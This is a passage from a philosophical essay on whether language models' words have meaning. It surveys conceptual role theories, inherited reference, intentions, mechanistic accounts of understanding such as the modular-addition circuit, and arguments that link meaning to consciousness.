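One problem is that meaning becomes too fragile. If every link counts toward meaning, a cook who learns that hamburgers are named after Hamburg would mean something new by "hamburger", and perhaps by "lunch" too. Two people who argue about whether a hamburger is a sandwich have different links, so they would mean different things and wouldn't really be disagreeing. For a language model, every round of training would change the meaning of nearly everything. The theory could count only the most important links, but philosophers don't agree on which those are.

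The other objection is that links between symbols don't determine when a sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, illustrate this with an electronic gate whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. This pattern matches the truth table for "and", but the ones and zeros might stand for bright and dim lights. The pattern amounts to "and" only if its inputs can already be true or false.

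It is also unclear whether a language model learns inferences at all. "Pepper" often follows "salt and", but people don't infer pepper from salt. Millière and Buckner consider this the most serious difficulty. They add that Block wanted the links to extend to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks in any straightforward sense. Models that take in images and control robots come closer to meeting this requirement.

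Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, is more optimistic. He argues that models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so to predict it they have to learn how concepts are related. In his view they also have a weak kind of reference. Models of different languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary by matching the arrangements, without training on any translations. Language models and models of images can be matched in a similar way.

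Søgaard calls this reference weak because it links words to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself. There is good evidence that models learn structure, and since a model's measure of distance between words is fixed in advance, Newman's invented relations are not an obvious problem. But a match between two languages falls far short of reference. If we gave the man in the room a Chinese–Japanese dictionary, he could translate "hamburger" without knowing what it meant. A match with images is more promising, if something makes the images about hamburgers.

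### Whether a model's words refer to anything

The dictionary problem is close to the one Bender and Koller's octopus faces. The same written forms could go with many meanings, so a model can't learn from the forms alone which meaning is right.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that the words in the training text aren't bare forms, because people have already used them to talk about things. In one of their examples, retold by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved it. Yet when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. The name refers to him when she uses it because she picked it up from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model's words can refer to things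 in the same way.

Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this view of names, thought that borrowing a name also requires intending to use it as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't have this intention, so they aren't referring to the emperor. A model may not have this intention either, but Steffen Koch argues that it doesn't need to, because its design makes it continue the patterns in its training text, and this keeps its use of a name in line with past use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether, arguing that people can refer to someone even when they repeat a name involuntarily.

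Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions are essential to meaning. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge her statement false, even though her words are true on the other reading, which is the one her listeners would choose. Her intention settles what she said. If a language model wrote the same sentence with no intention behind it, nothing would settle which kind of bat the sentence was about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every word has this problem, since any string of letters could have belonged to a language with different conventions. They say we read meaning into a model's output, as we might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence.

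Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that models lack the right intentions is weaker. They don't require an intention to be very sophisticated. When Sita says "bat", she intends the animal if her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the cricket bat, led her to speak. They deny that a model has anything like this, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever bat the text is about. That is true only of the numbers that go into the first layer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how later layers add information from the surrounding words, so that "bank" near "mud" and "fish" comes to be represented as a riverbank. If researchers could alter such a representation of "bat" and so change the model's next sentence from one about wings to one about cricket, that would show that the representation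 distinguished the two bats and affected what the model wrote. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, it would be at least a candidate for an intention.

They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would be identical to one trained on English. They infer that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But people who meant something else by "bat" would normally write different sentences about bats. The texts could match only if the community's world differed from ours in a way that exactly offset the difference in meanings, and then a person might also be unable to tell the two languages apart from the texts alone.

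Models can apparently also name new things. For example, a model may draw a picture with typed characters and make up a name for one part of it. Nobody has used that name before, so the model can't have inherited its reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that if the best explanation of a model's behaviour attributes intentions to it, it has the intentions it needs to introduce a name.

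Inherited reference plausibly explains why a model's sentences are about Peano or hamburgers, but it doesn't show that the model understands those sentences. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* is about pesticides, but the photocopier doesn't understand it. Søgaard imagines a model that trained on a lot of text but learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. This model has the same causal links to human writers as a good model, so those links can't explain why the good model understands better. Semantic content in the output is therefore not enough for understanding, though understanding may still require it.

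### Understanding as finding connections

Beckmann and Queloz look for the difference inside the model. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first level, a model connects different appearances of the same thing, as when a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second, it represents facts about how things are connected and tracks those that change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. At the third, it finds a principle that connects many facts.

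Their main example of a principle is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

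The researchers found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle on a circle and add the angles. It did this at several frequencies at once. For the numbers *a* and *b*, a possible answer *c* gets the following score at frequency *k*:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

The right answer always scores 1, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. At a low frequency, its neighbours score almost as well. A high frequency separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some answers further away. Adding the scores solves both problems. The real network used five frequencies, but two are enough to show how this works for 55 + 71:

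| Possible answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The researchers tested this explanation by disabling parts of the network at different points in training. The circle method had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came as the network lost its memorised answers. It lost them because training also penalised large weights, which favoured a compact solution.

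This account usefully distinguishes understanding a subject from memorising answers about it, but it doesn't avoid semantic content. Beckmann and Queloz say understanding must rest on connections that actually hold. A network that had learned an equally neat method for a clock with 112 hours would connect just as many sums, but we would say it had misunderstood the task. They also accept that a model's features can apply wrongly, and they borrow Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that training gives those features functions. Without some standard of correctness, the circle method is only an efficient way to produce outputs. Searle could follow it with a pencil and a table of cosines without knowing that the symbols stood for numbers.

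Larger models rarely use a single method for a task. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of principles, shortcuts and memorised text working at once. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms that respond to the subject matter can override it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument that starts from "All apples are vegetations" than one that starts from "All apples are edible fruits". So a model may contain a mechanism for understanding logic and still get a particular argument wrong. It makes more sense to ask which mechanism produced an answer than whether the model understands in general.

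### Whether meaning has to be conscious

Some philosophers think that no mechanism can give a system understanding unless the system is conscious. In 2010 Searle described the Chinese Room as showing that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or for thoughts that are about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose argues from ordinary usage that intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness.

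Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, object that this confuses meaning with being aware of meaning. When Évariste Galois defined a mathematical group, the definition had consequences that nobody had thought of. They conclude that meaning has its own structure, and that a language model can work with this structure unconsciously. They agree with Searle about the original room, because its rulebook doesn't model how meanings are related. The Galois example shows that a definition can have consequences nobody is aware of, but not that anything can *understand* those consequences without being aware of them, which is what Penrose denies.

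Arsiwalla (2024), in *Qualia and the Formal Structure of Meaning*, ties meaning to consciousness even more closely, proposing that the felt quality of an experience is a kind of meaning. Examples include being moved by music and the "eureka" moment when a problem suddenly makes sense. Arsiwalla calls this meaning semantic but says that it doesn't represent anything. Since a feeling of significance isn't true or false, it is better seen as a candidate for non-semantic meaning, and a fairly natural one. But it isn't the same as understanding, because a student can have a eureka moment about a proof that contains a mistake, or follow a correct proof without feeling much.

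Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious model might understand nothing. He imagines a person carefully copying Egyptian hieroglyphs they can't read. The copier is conscious and directed toward a goal, but finds no meaning in the signs. Krzanowski calls this kind of directedness *procedural*, and contrasts it with the *semantic* directedness of beliefs and judgements, which aim at truth. He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models are conscious and have procedural directedness. But he thinks they would still lack understanding, because they have no states that are right or wrong for the models themselves.

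The copier illustrates why having a target isn't enough for understanding, and it raises the same problem for anyone who hopes to explain understanding with Hutto and Myin's contentless directedness. Krzanowski's case against actual models is less convincing. He points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would write fluent nonsense and couldn't tell that it was meaningless. But a child who heard only nonsense wouldn't learn to understand language either, and that doesn't show that children who hear meaningful language fail to understand it. He also relies on the fact that training optimises probabilities rather than truth, which comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. If a model detects that two of its statements conflict, works out which is false and withdraws it, Krzanowski needs to explain why this isn't the commitment to truth he has in mind.

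Suppose a model tells a user that hamburgers usually contain beef. What we can say it understands depends on which notion of meaning we use:

| Notion of meaning | What we could say the model understands |
|---|---|
| Carried information | Nothing yet; its activations show that the text is about hamburgers |
| Exploited structure | How hamburgers, beef and other foods are related, if matching the relations counts as understanding |
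| Directedness or significance without content | At most, which replies serve its target or help to keep it going |
| Content as a gloss | Whatever it is useful to say that it understands |
| Conceptual role | What follows from something's being a hamburger |
| Reference inherited from human usage | Nothing yet; its words are about hamburgers, as a photocopy's would be |
| Content from training or use | That hamburgers usually contain beef, which it could get wrong |
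| Felt meaning | Nothing, unless it is conscious |
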